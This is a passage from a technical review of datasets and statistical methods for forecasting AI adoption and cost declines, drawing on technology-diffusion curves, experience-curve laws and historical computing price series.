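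Little data supports the 7.2-year figure as a starting point for forecasting AI. Three quarters of the series with a known date belong to technologies commercialised by 1936, and the scatter around the trend widens for newer ones. Technologies with data from many countries also influence the trend line more. When Greene and colleagues counted each technology once, using its median across countries, the year of commercialisation explained 18% of the variation instead of 27%, and the slope was roughly half as steep.

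Wagenvoort's Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026), found a similar acceleration among 120 mature technologies but noted that part of it may reflect how they were selected. The thesis included only technologies that had reached at least 80% of their estimated ceiling, which a slow technology from 1990 has not had time to do. The recent technologies in the sample are therefore bound to be fast, much as those in CHAT are bound to have short adoption lags.

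Technologies also spread faster when they cost less per unit in their first year, used fewer kilograms of material per dollar of value, and wore out or went out of date sooner. These effects are modest. The fitted slope for cost implies that a tenfold lower unit cost raises steepness by about 0.02, the same as arriving a decade later. None of the three explains more than 7% of the variation between series by itself.

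Greene and colleagues found that replacements for existing technologies spread more slowly than new kinds of product, with median growth durations of about 34 years for replacements and 20 for the rest. They had expected the opposite, since a market for replacements already exists. Technologies with both individual and business customers spread slowest, though the researchers had expected them to spread fastest. Individuals seemed to adopt faster than firms, but the order reversed when the researchers held unit cost constant. Consumer products may have spread quickly mainly because they were cheap.

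Country characteristics explained less of the variation than technology characteristics did. State capacity, or how well a government can carry out its policies, explained 2%, and research spending had no significant effect. No combination of characteristics explained more than 32%.

Because the models explain at most 32% of the variance, the typical error around their predictions is still at least 82% as large as the spread of the raw data ($\sqrt{1-0.32}\approx 0.82$). Knowing a technology's age, cost and complexity, along with the kind of country adopting it, would therefore narrow the range of plausible speeds by less than a fifth. Even this is probably an overestimate, because the researchers measured how well the models fit the same data they used to build them. A forecaster can use these characteristics to help choose sensible donors, but not to derive a growth duration for AI.

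### What this implies for software

On most of these characteristics, an AI chatbot resembles the technologies that spread quickly. It is new, costs each user little and weighs nothing, and its developer replaces it within months. If the patterns in HATCH hold for software, AI should spread faster than the median technology.

It is uncertain whether they do hold, because HATCH includes very little software. It covers social media use and podcasting, each with data from fewer than ten countries, but its better-documented digital entries are devices and connections, such as cell phones and household internet access. Users of those technologies had to buy equipment or wait for a network to reach them, whereas most chatbot users already had both. The regression on materials also cannot include a weightless product, because it uses the logarithm of kilograms per dollar, and the logarithm of zero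 is undefined.

Greene and colleagues found no link between adoption speed and unit cost, material use or lifetime among technologies that mainly firms adopt. The features that make a chatbot easy for a person to try may therefore be little help in predicting how fast companies will reorganise their work around one. AI is also sold to both individuals and firms. Technologies sold to both are the slowest group in the table, although the group contains only 19 technologies and their slowness may have other causes.

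Some of the categories AI falls into depend on what a forecaster means by AI. A chatbot is simple to use but extremely complex to build, and the medians for simple and complex technologies differ by 14 years. The data centres behind it are large, expensive and require a lot of material, so a forecast of computing capacity should probably draw more on infrastructure and energy supply than on cell phones.

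### The ceiling problem

The steepness of a logistic curve measures how fast a technology spreads relative to its own ceiling. Once adoption has leveled off, the data show roughly where that ceiling is. Until then, the forecaster has to estimate or assume it, and the choice changes the calculated speed.

Suppose the share of people who use some AI product rises from 10% to 20% in two years. Given a ceiling $L$, two observations $y_1$ and $y_2$ determine the steepness:

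$$k=\frac{1}{t_2-t_1}\ln\frac{y_2\,(L-y_1)}{y_1\,(L-y_2)}.$$

The same two observations give very different curves depending on the assumed ceiling. With a ceiling of 100%, the fraction is $(20\times 90)/(10\times 80)=2.25$, so $k$ is 0.405. The fraction rises to 3 with a ceiling of 40% and to 6 with a ceiling of 25%.

| Assumed ceiling | Steepness (k) | Growth duration (years) | Share after 2 more years | Share after 4 more years |
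|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.405 | 10.8 | 36% | 56% |
| 40% | 0.549 | 8.0 | 30% | 36% |
| 25% | 0.896 | 4.9 | 24% | 25% |

HATCH measures adoption speed by growth duration. A short duration means that a technology will soon approach its limit, which may be low. The bottom row has the shortest duration, even though the product there has nearly stopped gaining users. A growth duration of 4.9 years is therefore not a sign of explosive adoption.

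At a much earlier stage, the ceiling has little effect on the estimated speed. If the share had instead risen from 1% to 2% in two years, the same three ceilings would give growth durations of 12.5, 12.2 and 11.9 years. Use grows almost exponentially at this stage, so the growth rate can be estimated from the data even though the ceiling cannot. A forecaster can therefore compare AI's early growth with that of the donors without choosing a ceiling, as long as AI and the donors are all well below their ceilings.

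Wagenvoort tested whether statistical fitting can recover the ceiling from early data, using artificial series whose true ceilings were known. Each simulation generated a logistic curve with random noise, cut it off partway and fitted a new curve to what remained. Wagenvoort ran 10,000 simulations at each cut-off, with 50 observations in each simulation.

When the curves had reached 5% of their true ceiling, a fitting method designed for the kind of noise in the data gave a median estimate of only about 40% of that ceiling. Ordinary nonlinear least squares, the general method that Greene and colleagues used, gave a median of about 70%, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from a fifth of the true ceiling to 20 times it. The downward bias lasted until the curves had reached 30% to 40% of their ceiling.

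The estimated midpoint also came too early. When the true curve was at 5% of its ceiling, the median estimate put the midpoint seven years away instead of ten. The forecasts stayed close to the true curve until it reached about 20% of its ceiling, then fell below it. Wagenvoort suggests this could partly explain Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run.

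Forecasters have long known about the low bias. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, describes how many people, often amateurs, fitted S-curves to total COVID-19 infections early in the pandemic. American infections followed two successive logistic steps between March and July 2020, and a curve fitted to the first would have missed the second. The survey recommends trying several fits that weight the data points differently and choosing the one with the highest ceiling. This helps counter the bias, but Wagenvoort's least-squares estimates were so scattered that the highest ceiling could also be absurdly high.

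A better approach is to also use data from other technologies. Wagenvoort and three co-authors began with 1,362 series from HATCH, CHAT, Our World in Data and other sources. They kept a series only if it had at least ten observations, with at least five from before the technology reached 35% of its ceiling, and a final level above 80% of that ceiling. After they removed duplicates and poor-quality data, 120 technologies remained. They then forecast each technology using only its early data and an initial probability distribution for its growth rate and noise, which reflected the range across the whole group.

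Forecasts made at 5% of the ceiling were typically within a factor of two of what happened, even over long horizons. That is encouraging for such an early stage, and it supports the basic idea of a donor pool. But the test was easier than a real forecast of AI. All 120 technologies had succeeded and levelled off, and it was clear only afterwards when each had reached 5%. Only 68 had enough early data for a forecast from that point.

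The same method shows how little early data reveal about a technology that is still growing. Solar power has decades of records, yet the 90% range places it anywhere from 0.3% to 14% of its eventual ceiling. The largest ceiling in that range is nearly 50 times the smallest. A forecaster with a few years of AI data should expect to be at least as uncertain, unless the measure has a natural maximum.

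Incomplete adoption curves may also distort HATCH's speeds. The filters that Greene and colleagues describe do not require a series to have passed its midpoint. If the fit puts the ceiling too low for a technology that is still spreading, it can also overstate the technology's speed, as in the table above. Recent technologies are the most likely to be still spreading, so the fitting could account for some of the measured acceleration since 1743. Greene and colleagues found that their results held when they controlled for the number of observations, but a long series can still be far from its ceiling.

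### Household percentages

One way around the ceiling problem is to use a measure with a known maximum. Our World in Data's *Share of United States households using specific technologies* (2026) gives the percentage of American households using each of a range of mostly consumer technologies. No series can exceed 100%, so a forecaster can average the levels without first converting them into speeds. Our World in Data took the figures from a collection by the technology analyst Horace Dediu, earlier work by Comin and Hobijn, and other sources.

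Adoption speed can also be measured directly from the percentages, without fitting a curve. Tech Brew's *Tech Adoption Rates Keep Getting Steeper* (2019) uses the chart to measure how long each technology took to go from about 10% to 90% of households. The car took 74 years, the telephone 66, the stove 54 and colour television 19.

These figures measure the time a technology took to go from 10% to 90% of all households, whereas HATCH's growth durations run from 10% to 90% of each technology's own ceiling. A product that levels off at 60% of households therefore has a growth duration but no household figure. A list of household times leaves out every technology that fell short of 90%, including any that rose quickly and then stopped.

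Small differences in start and end points also matter. DataHub's *Technology Adoption Rates in the United States*, an extract of seven of the same series, gives roughly 80 years for the telephone's rise from "early penetration" to "near-saturation". That is 14 years longer than Tech Brew's figure, although both use Our World in Data's numbers. Anyone who quotes such a figure for comparison with AI should give its start and end percentages.

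The household figures also don't all measure the same thing. Our World in Data describes them as households with "access or adoption" and notes that the definition differs from one technology to another. Many more households can have access to a technology than use it, particularly with AI, which developers now build into products that people already own.

Household adoption rates aren't directly comparable with rates for individuals, because a household counts as an adopter if even one member owns the technology. Tech Brew, for example, followed its household figures with smartphone ownership among American adults, which was close to 85% in cities and suburbs. If half of all adults owned a device and ownership were random, three quarters of two-adult households would have at least one. AI adoption measured by a survey of individuals would therefore look slow beside household series, even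 if AI were spreading at the same pace.

Growth rates from fitted curves may not differ much between technologies measured as percentages and those measured as absolute amounts. In Wagenvoort's sample of 120 technologies, 42 were measured as shares and 78 as absolute amounts, and the growth rates of the two groups did not differ significantly. This gives some support to HATCH's practice of comparing speeds across both kinds of measure. The levels are still not interchangeable, and the share series tended to start later in a technology's rise, so they have less data on the early stage, which matters most for AI.

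These percentages are probably the best donors available for forecasting how many American households will use AI, but they are much less useful for forecasting business adoption or how much AI people use. Our World in Data dates the compilation's latest update to July 2019, before the current wave of AI products, so the AI series has to come from another source and should match the compilation's household definition as closely as possible.

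### The Oxford compilation

Tankwa and Vazquez Bassat (2025), in *Comprehensive national-level technology adoption dataset (1720-2022)*, assembled a third large collection at the University of Oxford. It combines data from 32 international sources to fill gaps in the places and years that earlier compilations covered. It covers 292 territories, far more than the number of countries today, so the total presumably includes dependencies and states that no longer exist.

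The dataset's most useful feature for forecasting may be its file of descriptions. For each technology, Tankwa and Vazquez Bassat list a common name, a more detailed name, the sector, and the year and country of invention. A forecaster can use the invention years to align the donors by age, and the two names to find series that describe the same technology.

The large collections also overlap, so combining them yields fewer distinct donors than the sum of their sizes. When Wagenvoort and co-authors pooled HATCH, CHAT and other sources, 457 series passed the tests for length and completeness, but these covered only 155 distinct technologies. Adding the Oxford data to such a pool would likely add more duplicates.

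In the related working paper *Technological progress at national level*, Tankwa, Vasquez Bassat and colleagues (2025) analysed 27 technology datasets with good coverage of countries and years. They judged the logistic curve a robust description of national adoption, a more favourable conclusion than the one drawn from CHAT. The difference may come partly from their choice of well-covered series. Like Greene and colleagues, they found that adoption had sped up over time, especially in information and communication technologies.

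They also found that the countries that adopt a technology first often take longer to complete the process than those that follow, which can copy what worked and avoid some of the risk. A median across all countries, such as HATCH's 27.5 years, mixes the two groups and could make adoption look too fast for a leading country. A forecast for the United States should rely on donor series from the countries that led each technology, often but not always the United States itself. Follower series are a better match for a country that takes up AI later, but a steep curve does not mean that the country will catch up soon, because it will also have started later.

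## The Performance Curve Database: how fast technologies get cheaper

A forecaster of AI prices needs donor technologies with records of cost rather than adoption. Béla Nagy and collaborators at the Santa Fe Institute collected such records in the Performance Curve Database. A performance curve plots a technology's cost or performance against time, or against the amount produced so far. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used the database to test whether simple rules can predict costs, in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*.

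### What the database contains

The 2013 analysis covers 62 technologies. For each, the database gives the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit and the number of units produced each year. Each series had to cover at least ten years without gaps, and the longest covers 39. It also had to use the same functional unit throughout, such as a kilowatt-hour, although the quality of that unit could change. Nagy's team included every series they could find that met these conditions, drawing on research articles, government reports and market research, so the selection of technologies depended on what data was available.

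Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started from a slightly larger set of 66 series. They studied only costs and did not need production figures, so they could add DNA sequencing. They classify 43 of the 66 as chemicals, including metals such as aluminium. The chemical data come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book and end at about that date. Computing and electronics contribute only four series: transistors, DRAM memory chips, hard disk drives and laser diodes. Farmer and Lafond removed near-duplicates, but aluminium, magnesium and low-density polyethylene still appear twice each.

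The cost data are still available in Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time*, which includes all the series and spans 1929 to 2013. It has no production figures, so relating cost to production also requires the original database. The units vary widely. For example, a copy hosted on the site Baselight lists urea in 1966 dollars per pound and Danish wind turbines in kroner per kilowatt. Forecasters can still compare log rates (yearly changes in the natural logarithm of cost), because these do not depend on the unit.

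Farmer and Lafond wanted technologies that were improving, so they tested each series for a downward trend. They dropped a technology if a series with no underlying trend would show an average fall at least that large more than 10% of the time. Thirteen technologies failed, including crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear electricity, and 53 remained. A technology could get cheaper and still fail. The price of Brazilian ethanol fell by about 5% a year over 25 years but fluctuated too much to pass.

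The table gives Farmer and Lafond's estimates for some of the 53 technologies, with nuclear electricity for contrast. Noise is the standard deviation of the yearly changes in log cost.

| Technology | Years of data | Log rate | Yearly change in cost | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −0.84 | −57% | 0.83 |
| Hard disk drives | 20 | −0.58 | −44% | 0.32 |
| Transistors | 38 | −0.50 | −39% | 0.24 |
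| DRAM | 37 | −0.45 | −36% | 0.38 |
| Laser diodes | 13 | −0.36 | −30% | 0.29 |
| Polyester fibre | 13 | −0.12 | −11% | 0.10 |
| Solar modules | 34 | −0.10 | −10% | 0.15 |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | 20 | −0.04 | −4% | 0.05 |
| Milk (US) | 79 | −0.02 | −2% | 0.02 |
| Nuclear electricity (dropped) | 20 | +0.13 | +14% | 0.22 |

The table has a gap in the middle because no technology falls between laser diodes and polyester fibre, the fastest of the 48 slower technologies. A forecaster who wants donors that became cheaper at anything like the pace of computing has five to choose from, and two of those have only 13 years of data.

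### Moore's, Wright's and Sahal's laws

Gordon Moore, a former chief executive of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more generally, for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year. If $c_t$ is the cost of a unit in year $t$, then

$$c_t=c_0e^{-\mu t},$$

where $\mu$ is the log rate with its sign reversed. Nothing but the passage of time enters the formula, so on this view neither research budgets nor sales make any difference.

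Wright's law is older. In 1936 Theodore Wright observed that aeroplanes became cheaper as manufacturers built more of them. If $x_t$ is the total number of units ever produced, the law is

$$c_t=Bx_t^{-\omega}.$$

Each doubling of $x_t$ multiplies the cost by $2^{-\omega}$. If $\omega$ is 0.33, cost falls by about 20% per doubling. Economists often interpret this as learning by doing, with cumulative production as a proxy for the effort people have put into a product.

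The two laws seem to disagree about what causes progress, but in 1979 Devendra Sahal showed that they can be impossible to tell apart. Suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially:

$$x_t=Ae^{gt}, \quad\text{so that}\quad t=\frac{1}{g}\ln\frac{x_t}{A}.$$

Putting this expression for $t$ into Moore's law gives

$$c_t=c_0\left(\frac{x_t}{A}\right)^{-\mu/g},$$

which is Wright's law with $\omega=\mu/g$. Any technology that obeys one law then obeys the other, and a chart of past costs cannot show whether time or production did the work.

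Nagy and co-authors found that production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, and that the measured $\omega$ was close to $\mu/g$ across the 62 technologies. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) found the same in 51 technologies in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*. For solar modules, cost fell at a log rate of $\mu = 0.121$ and cumulative production grew at $g = 0.318$, which predicts an $\omega$ of 0.38, the same as the direct estimate.

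They also explained why cumulative production looks so regular even when factories have good and bad years. A running total smooths out whatever goes into it. If annual production grows at an average log rate of $g$ with volatility $\sigma_q$, the volatility of growth in the total is approximately

$$\sigma_x\approx\sigma_q\sqrt{\tanh(g/2)}.$$

With $g$ at 0.1, cumulative production is less than a quarter as volatile as annual production. But part of the regularity may come from the method. Records rarely start with the first unit made, so Lafond and colleagues estimated earlier production by assuming that it had grown at the average rate of the recorded years. That assumption pushes the total towards an exponential path.

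Sahal's formula matches direct estimates of $\omega$ less closely where production was erratic. For Danish wind turbines, the formula gives 0.11, but the direct estimate is 0.07.

### Testing the laws on the past

Nagy's team compared the laws' forecasts by hindcasting. For each starting year, they fitted each law to the earlier data by least squares and forecast the cost in every later year of the series. They measured each error as the difference between the logarithms of the actual and predicted cost.

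The researchers also tested four rules besides Moore's and Wright's laws. The first was Wright's law with a one-year lag. The second was Goddard's law, which relates cost to annual instead of cumulative production, on the assumption that progress comes from economies of scale. The other two combined Wright's law with Goddard's and with Moore's. The Wright–Moore combination fitted past data well, but its extra parameter had mostly fitted noise, and it forecast so badly that they left it out of the final comparison.

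The other five rules yielded 37,745 forecast errors. Nagy and colleagues found that the square root of the absolute log error grew in a straight line with the forecast horizon $h$, in years:

$$\sqrt{|\text{error}|}\approx a+bh.$$

The starting error $a$ was between 0.16 and 0.19 for all five rules, and the slope $b$ was between 0.024 and 0.028. The paper's summary describes this slope as growth of 2.5% a year, which readers could easily mistake for growth in the price error itself. At the middle of each range, a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.1 after one year, 1.5 after ten and 3 after twenty. These factors assume base-10 logarithms, as the paper's charts imply.

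Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law was worse at short horizons, which suggests that accumulated experience matters as well as the current scale of production. But it was not much worse, so scale probably matters too. *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects on power generation technology* (Pratama, Gidden and colleagues, 2025) argues for separating the two effects and warns that relying on learning alone may underestimate cost declines for new technologies.

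The small lead for Wright's law deserves some suspicion. Moore's law forecasts the cost in a given year, while Wright's law forecasts the cost at a given level of production. The hindcasts supplied the production that actually followed, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. Lafond and colleagues gave Wright's law the same advantage in their test, and it still beat Moore's law only slightly. When one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off in the same direction.

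Errors varied roughly ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting rules. The starting error varied by about 0.27 between technologies and 0.03 between rules, while the slope varied by 0.033 and 0.004 respectively. Beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium, none of which changed price quickly, were among the easiest to forecast. So a forecaster should spend more time choosing donors than choosing between Moore and Wright.

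The choice between the laws does matter if production departs from exponential growth. If a shortage of electricity stopped the growth of AI use, Wright's law would predict that prices fall more slowly, while Moore's law would predict that they keep falling at the same rate. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that their database contains too few departures from exponential growth to settle which law would be right. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of later work on these models, including an attempt to use the Second World War as a natural experiment on whether demand drives costs down.

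### Costs as a random walk

Nagy and co-authors fitted a fixed trend line, which treats every departure from the line as temporary. Suppose a product on a trend of 10% yearly falls should cost $100 this year, but a shortage has pushed it to $120. A trend line predicts about $90 for next year, as if the shortage had never happened. Farmer and Lafond used a random walk with drift instead, which starts from the latest price and predicts $108. In symbols, with $y_t$ as the logarithm of cost,

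$$y_t=y_{t-1}-\mu+n_t,$$

where the drift is $-\mu$ and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $K$. Each shock permanently shifts the path. Farmer and Lafond report that this version forecast better on average, especially at short horizons.

The forecast extends today's cost at the estimated drift, which is the average of the last $m$ yearly changes. The intermediate values cancel when the changes are added up, so the estimate depends only on the first and last costs in the window. One odd price at either end can distort the forecast.

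The forecast goes wrong for two reasons. First, new shocks accumulate, and after $h$ years they contribute a variance of $hK^2$. The estimated drift is also slightly off. An average of $m$ independent changes has a variance of $K^2/m$, and extending it over $h$ years multiplies the error by $h$ and the variance by $h^2$. Adding the two parts gives

$$\text{Var}(\text{error})=K^2\left(h+\frac{h^2}{m}\right).$$

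For a ten-year forecast of a technology with yearly noise of 0.1, ten past changes give a variance of $0.01\times(10+10)=0.2$. The standard deviation is 0.447, so roughly two thirds of outcomes should fall within a factor of $e^{0.447}\approx1.6$ of the forecast. With four past changes, about as many as AI has had since the release of ChatGPT, the variance is $0.01\times(10+25)=0.35$ and the factor is 1.8. Most of that variance comes from not knowing the drift. Uncertainty about the drift adds more variance than future shocks do when the forecast covers more years than the past data.

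These figures are optimistic, partly because they are calculated as if the noise were known, whereas a forecaster has to estimate it from the same few changes. When errors are expressed in units of the estimated noise, having only $m$ changes multiplies the mean squared error by $(m-1)/(m-3)$, which is 1.3 for ten changes and 3 for four. With three changes, the mean squared error is infinite.

They also assume that shocks are independent, but a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by letting a share $\theta$ of each shock carry over into the following year. The variance then becomes

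$$\frac{K^2}{1+\theta^2}\left[\left((1+\theta)^2-\frac{2\theta}{m}\right)\left(h+\frac{h^2}{m}\right)-2\theta\right].$$

They needed a $\theta$ of 0.63 to match the errors in their hindcasts. Each correction below is applied separately to the ten-year example.

| Assumption | Typical factor, 10 past changes | Typical factor, 4 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise known, shocks independent | 1.6 | 1.8 |
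| Noise estimated from the same data | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Noise known, shocks correlated ($\theta=0.63$) | 1.8 | 2.1 |

Noise of 0.1 is also too low for a technology that improves quickly. Across the 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that noise was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the rate of improvement. By that formula, a cost that halves every year would have noise of about 0.55. With four past changes and independent shocks, the ten-year forecast would be a thousandfold fall, give or take a factor of 25. The formula is uncertain at such speeds because only the five fast technologies improve at anything close to that rate.

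### The solar forecast for 2020

Nagy and colleagues illustrated their method by forecasting the cost of electricity from household solar panels. Using Moore's law and data from 1977 to 2009, they predicted 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The ranges show the expected size of the error and are not confidence limits, so an outcome somewhat above 12 cents would not have refuted the method. Solar costs had risen shortly before 2009, partly because materials became more expensive. The fitted trend assumes that rise was temporary, so the forecast begins with a sharp drop in its first year.

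Testing the forecast fairly requires the cost of household solar electricity in 2020, in the same dollars and for similar sunlight. The later figures Farmer and Lafond cite are for large plants and predate 2020. German solar plants produced electricity for 9 to 16 cents in 2013, and a developer in Dubai won a contract in 2014 with a bid of 6 cents. Nagy and co-authors estimate that solar electricity costs about two thirds as much at industrial scale as it does for households, so the Dubai bid corresponds to roughly 9 cents for a household in a very sunny place. That is consistent with the forecast path but does not test it, so such figures don't justify counting the fall in solar prices since 2009 as a success for the method.

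Farmer and Lafond made a separate forecast for solar modules, the panels without installation or wiring. They expected the price to keep falling by about 10% a year from $0.82 per watt in 2013, and gave it about a 5% chance of being higher in 2030 than in 2013. Most of that 5% comes from the correlation between shocks, since their formula gives little more than 1% when shocks are independent.

### Are technologies draws from one ensemble?

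No single series in the database is long enough to show how reliable a ten-year forecast is, so both papers pool the series. Pooling depends on what Nagy and colleagues call their key postulate, that the processes behind technology costs are "generic except for technology-specific differences in parameters". Under this assumption, beer and transistors improve at different speeds, but their costs follow the same kind of random process. A forecaster may then treat each technology as a draw from one ensemble, and use the errors in beer forecasts to judge how far to trust a forecast for transistors.

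There is good evidence for this. Farmer and Lafond hindcast all 53 technologies using only five past changes at a time, which gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. They divided each error by the technology's own estimated noise and adjusted for the horizon. If the postulate holds, every technology's rescaled errors should follow the same bell-shaped distribution, a Student t. They did, apart from deviations similar to those in simulated data, and the errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts. The pattern also held in random halves of the dataset. Using longer windows of past data reduced the errors, as it should if each technology's rate is fairly stable.

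The simulations matched the errors only when Farmer and Lafond raised $\theta$ to 0.63, from an average of about 0.25 for individual technologies. They chose 0.63 using the same errors they were trying to explain. If the model were badly wrong, adjusting a single number could not have produced a match at all 20 horizons, but the higher value may compensate for things the model leaves out, such as rates that drift over time. Farmer and Lafond also think $\theta$ probably differs between technologies.

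A more serious problem is that 39 of the 53 technologies they tested are chemicals, so the ensemble is largely the mid-century chemical industry. Chemical companies bought many of the same raw materials in the same years, so the 39 series probably contain far fewer than 39 independent histories. Lafond and colleagues warn of "a strong sample bias" because the series come from cost curves already in the literature rather than from a representative sample of technologies.

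The trend test adds to this bias. Farmer and Lafond applied it to each complete series before they began hindcasting, so even a forecast made as if in 1960 covered only technologies that later data showed to have improved overall. A technology that improved for ten years and then became more expensive could fail the test and be excluded, along with its worst forecast errors. Even so, actual progress at horizons beyond 11 years tended to be slower than forecast, though the evidence is limited because few series are long enough. Pratama and colleagues warn of the opposite problem, that simple learning curves are too pessimistic about new technologies. The data on AI cover too short a period to show which applies.

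Rates of improvement can also change over longer periods. Both papers cite evidence that information technologies improved faster than exponentially over such periods, which a random walk with constant drift cannot reproduce. Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for periods of 50 years or less.

The most important limitation for a composite forecast is that these tests support borrowing the size of forecast errors from other technologies, but not the rate of improvement. Farmer and Lafond state that using many technologies did not affect their central forecast for solar. They took solar's rate entirely from its own history. A composite analogue, by contrast, takes its central forecast from the donors.

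Borrowing a rate can still make sense, because a rate estimated from only four changes is imprecise and the donors may improve it. But the result depends heavily on which technologies are used as donors. Suppose a new technology has noise of 0.1 and has become cheaper at a log rate of 0.20 over four years. A standard way to combine its rate with the donors' is to weight each source by its precision. The rates of the 48 slower technologies average about 0.06 and vary little, so these donors get most of the weight and the combined estimate is about 0.10. Adding the five fast technologies makes the donors' rates vary so much that they get little weight, and the estimate rises to about 0.19. The first estimate implies that cost will fall by 61% in ten years, and the second by 85%. We can't tell which pool the new technology belongs to from any statistic computed from its own four years of data.

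Researchers face a version of this choice even within a single technology such as solar, where every country installs the same product. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares forecasts of solar installation costs that use one Wright exponent for all countries with forecasts that estimate a separate exponent for each.

The random walk also weakens the usual argument for synthetic control, that a composite which has matched the target for years should keep responding as the target would. Farmer and Lafond's model treats the shocks to each technology as independent of the shocks to others. If that is right, a donor that matched every rise and dip in AI's price would be no better than another with the same average rate of change. But aligning technologies by age matters much less for costs than for adoption, because a constant percentage fall looks the same in a technology's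 fifth year as in its thirtieth. This helps because most series in the database begin when somebody started publishing prices, often long after the product went on sale.

DNA sequencing, the fastest donor, became 57% cheaper a year over its full record. An AI price that falls faster than that is outside the pool's range, no matter how a forecaster weights the donors.

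## Performance by function, and improvement rates inferred from patents

Most series in the Performance Curve Database follow a single product, so they become much less useful once something better replaces it. Koh and Magee (2008), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, instead followed functions, such as storing, transporting or transforming information or energy. A series on storing information can begin with punched cards and continue through magnetic tape to hard disks, as long as the amount each one holds for a given volume or price is known. Such a series can cover a far longer period than any single device was in use, which helps forecasters who need donors with long records.

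The unit is a functional performance metric, which *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation* (Magee, 2008) defines as output divided by input. Examples are watts per kilogram for an engine and bits per second per dollar for a communications link. *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) adds that the metric should include the factors that affect a buyer's decision. Chip speed alone would not be enough, since buyers also care about price.

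Koh and Magee compiled more than a century of data on each of three energy functions and compared the data with earlier results for information functions. Both kinds of technology improved roughly exponentially, with no clear ceiling and no jumps in capability when one device displaced another. Information technologies improved by 19% to 37% a year and energy technologies by 3% to 13%. Koh and Magee attribute the difference to modularity, since engineers can improve and test the parts of an information system separately, while the parts of an engine have to work together under physical limits on efficiency. AI fits this explanation only partly, because separate teams can improve the chips and the software that runs a model, but developers train the model itself as a whole.

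Industries that spend similar shares of revenue on research can improve their products at very different rates. In Magee's figures for 1965 to 2004, chipmakers spent 11% to 15% of revenue on research and turbine makers spent 9% to 19%, but chips improved by 35% a year and turbines by 4%.

Magee also fitted a logistic curve to Gordon Moore's original data on the number of components per chip. The fitted ceiling was below 10,000, but by 2008 chips had about a billion. The ceiling problem is worse here than in adoption data because performance has no natural maximum such as 100% of households.

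### Computing since 1850

The best-known functional series, from Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), tracks the cost of a standard computation from 1850 to 2006. Shape of Code's *How has the price of a computer changed over time?* (2025) points out that the cost of an operation works as a measure for every computer ever built.

Nordhaus's first entry is a clerk with pencil and paper. One unit of computing power is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. Mechanical calculators come next, followed by electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and microprocessors, for a total of 253 devices. The cost of each includes operating expenses and a yearly charge for the purchase price, assuming the machine runs 2,000 hours a year.

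By this measure, computing became about seven trillion times cheaper, at an average log rate of −0.19. Nordhaus's estimates of the rate for shorter periods vary widely.

| Period | Log rate of cost per computation |
|---|---|
| Before 1945 | −0.01 |
| 1945–1955 | −0.45 |
| 1955–1965 | −0.43 |
| 1965–1975 | −0.36 |
| 1975–1985 | −0.22 |
| 1985–1995 | −0.74 |
| 1995–2006 | −0.61 |

The cost of computing barely moved for almost a century, then began to fall quickly around 1944, as electronic machines replaced mechanical ones. The rate of decline still varied after the war. At the slowest post-war rate, computing would become about nine times cheaper in ten years, and at the fastest, about 1,700 times cheaper. A forecaster who treats computing as one donor with a single rate misses both the break around 1944 and the variation after it.

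The break Nordhaus found is in the growth rate of performance, so it doesn't strictly contradict Koh and Magee, who found no sudden jumps in its level. It fits poorly with Magee's further claim that Moore's 1965 prediction continued a 50-year-old trend, because Nordhaus's figures show rapid progress starting only about 20 years before the prediction. But the early data are weak. Nordhaus had reasonably reliable prices and speeds for only 12 technologies from before 1940, and estimates of some early machines' performance differ by a factor of three.

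A price series for AI could start the same way as Nordhaus's, with what people charged for a task before any model could do it. Prices would probably stay flat for a long time and then fall steeply. To compare the series with computing, a forecaster would have to align the two at the points where prices started to fall steeply, because a function such as arithmetic, which people did long before 1850, has no date of invention.

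### The price of computers and the price of computing

Nordhaus also compared the cost of computation with price indexes for computers. Most of these indexes are "hedonic", meaning that statisticians adjust prices for changes in features such as memory and disk space. All the rates below are relative to general inflation.

| What the series prices | Period | Log rate |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and peripherals (US government index) | 1969–2004 | −0.19 |
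| Personal computers (US government index) | 1990–2004 | −0.29 |
| Desktop computers (Chwelos, an academic study) | 1990–1998 | −0.37 |
| Computing power (Nordhaus) | 1969–2005 | −0.51 |
| Computing power (Nordhaus) | 1990–2002 | −0.58 |

The gap between measuring a device and measuring its function grows over time. Over 35 years, the government's rate for computers and peripherals implies a fall of about 700-fold, while Nordhaus's rate for computing power implies a fall of about 50 million-fold.

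Nordhaus gives two reasons for the gap. First, the government indexes adjusted for components and features instead of measuring how fast a machine completed a task. Second, computers came to do much more than compute. In late 2005, the processor accounted for $218 of the $809 price of a Dell desktop. Nordhaus considers the second reason more important, but the paper's worked example suggests otherwise. If computation made up all of a computer in 1965 and a quarter of one in 2005, removing the extras changes the yearly fall in price from 45% to 48%, which explains only a small part of the gap of about 32 percentage points.

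Both kinds of series are legitimate, but they suit different forecasts. Someone forecasting what companies will spend on AI products may want the price of the product, with all its extras, but forecasting when AI will become cheaper than a human worker at a given task needs the price of the function. For example, a chatbot subscription can stay at the same monthly price for years while the cost of each task it performs falls steeply.

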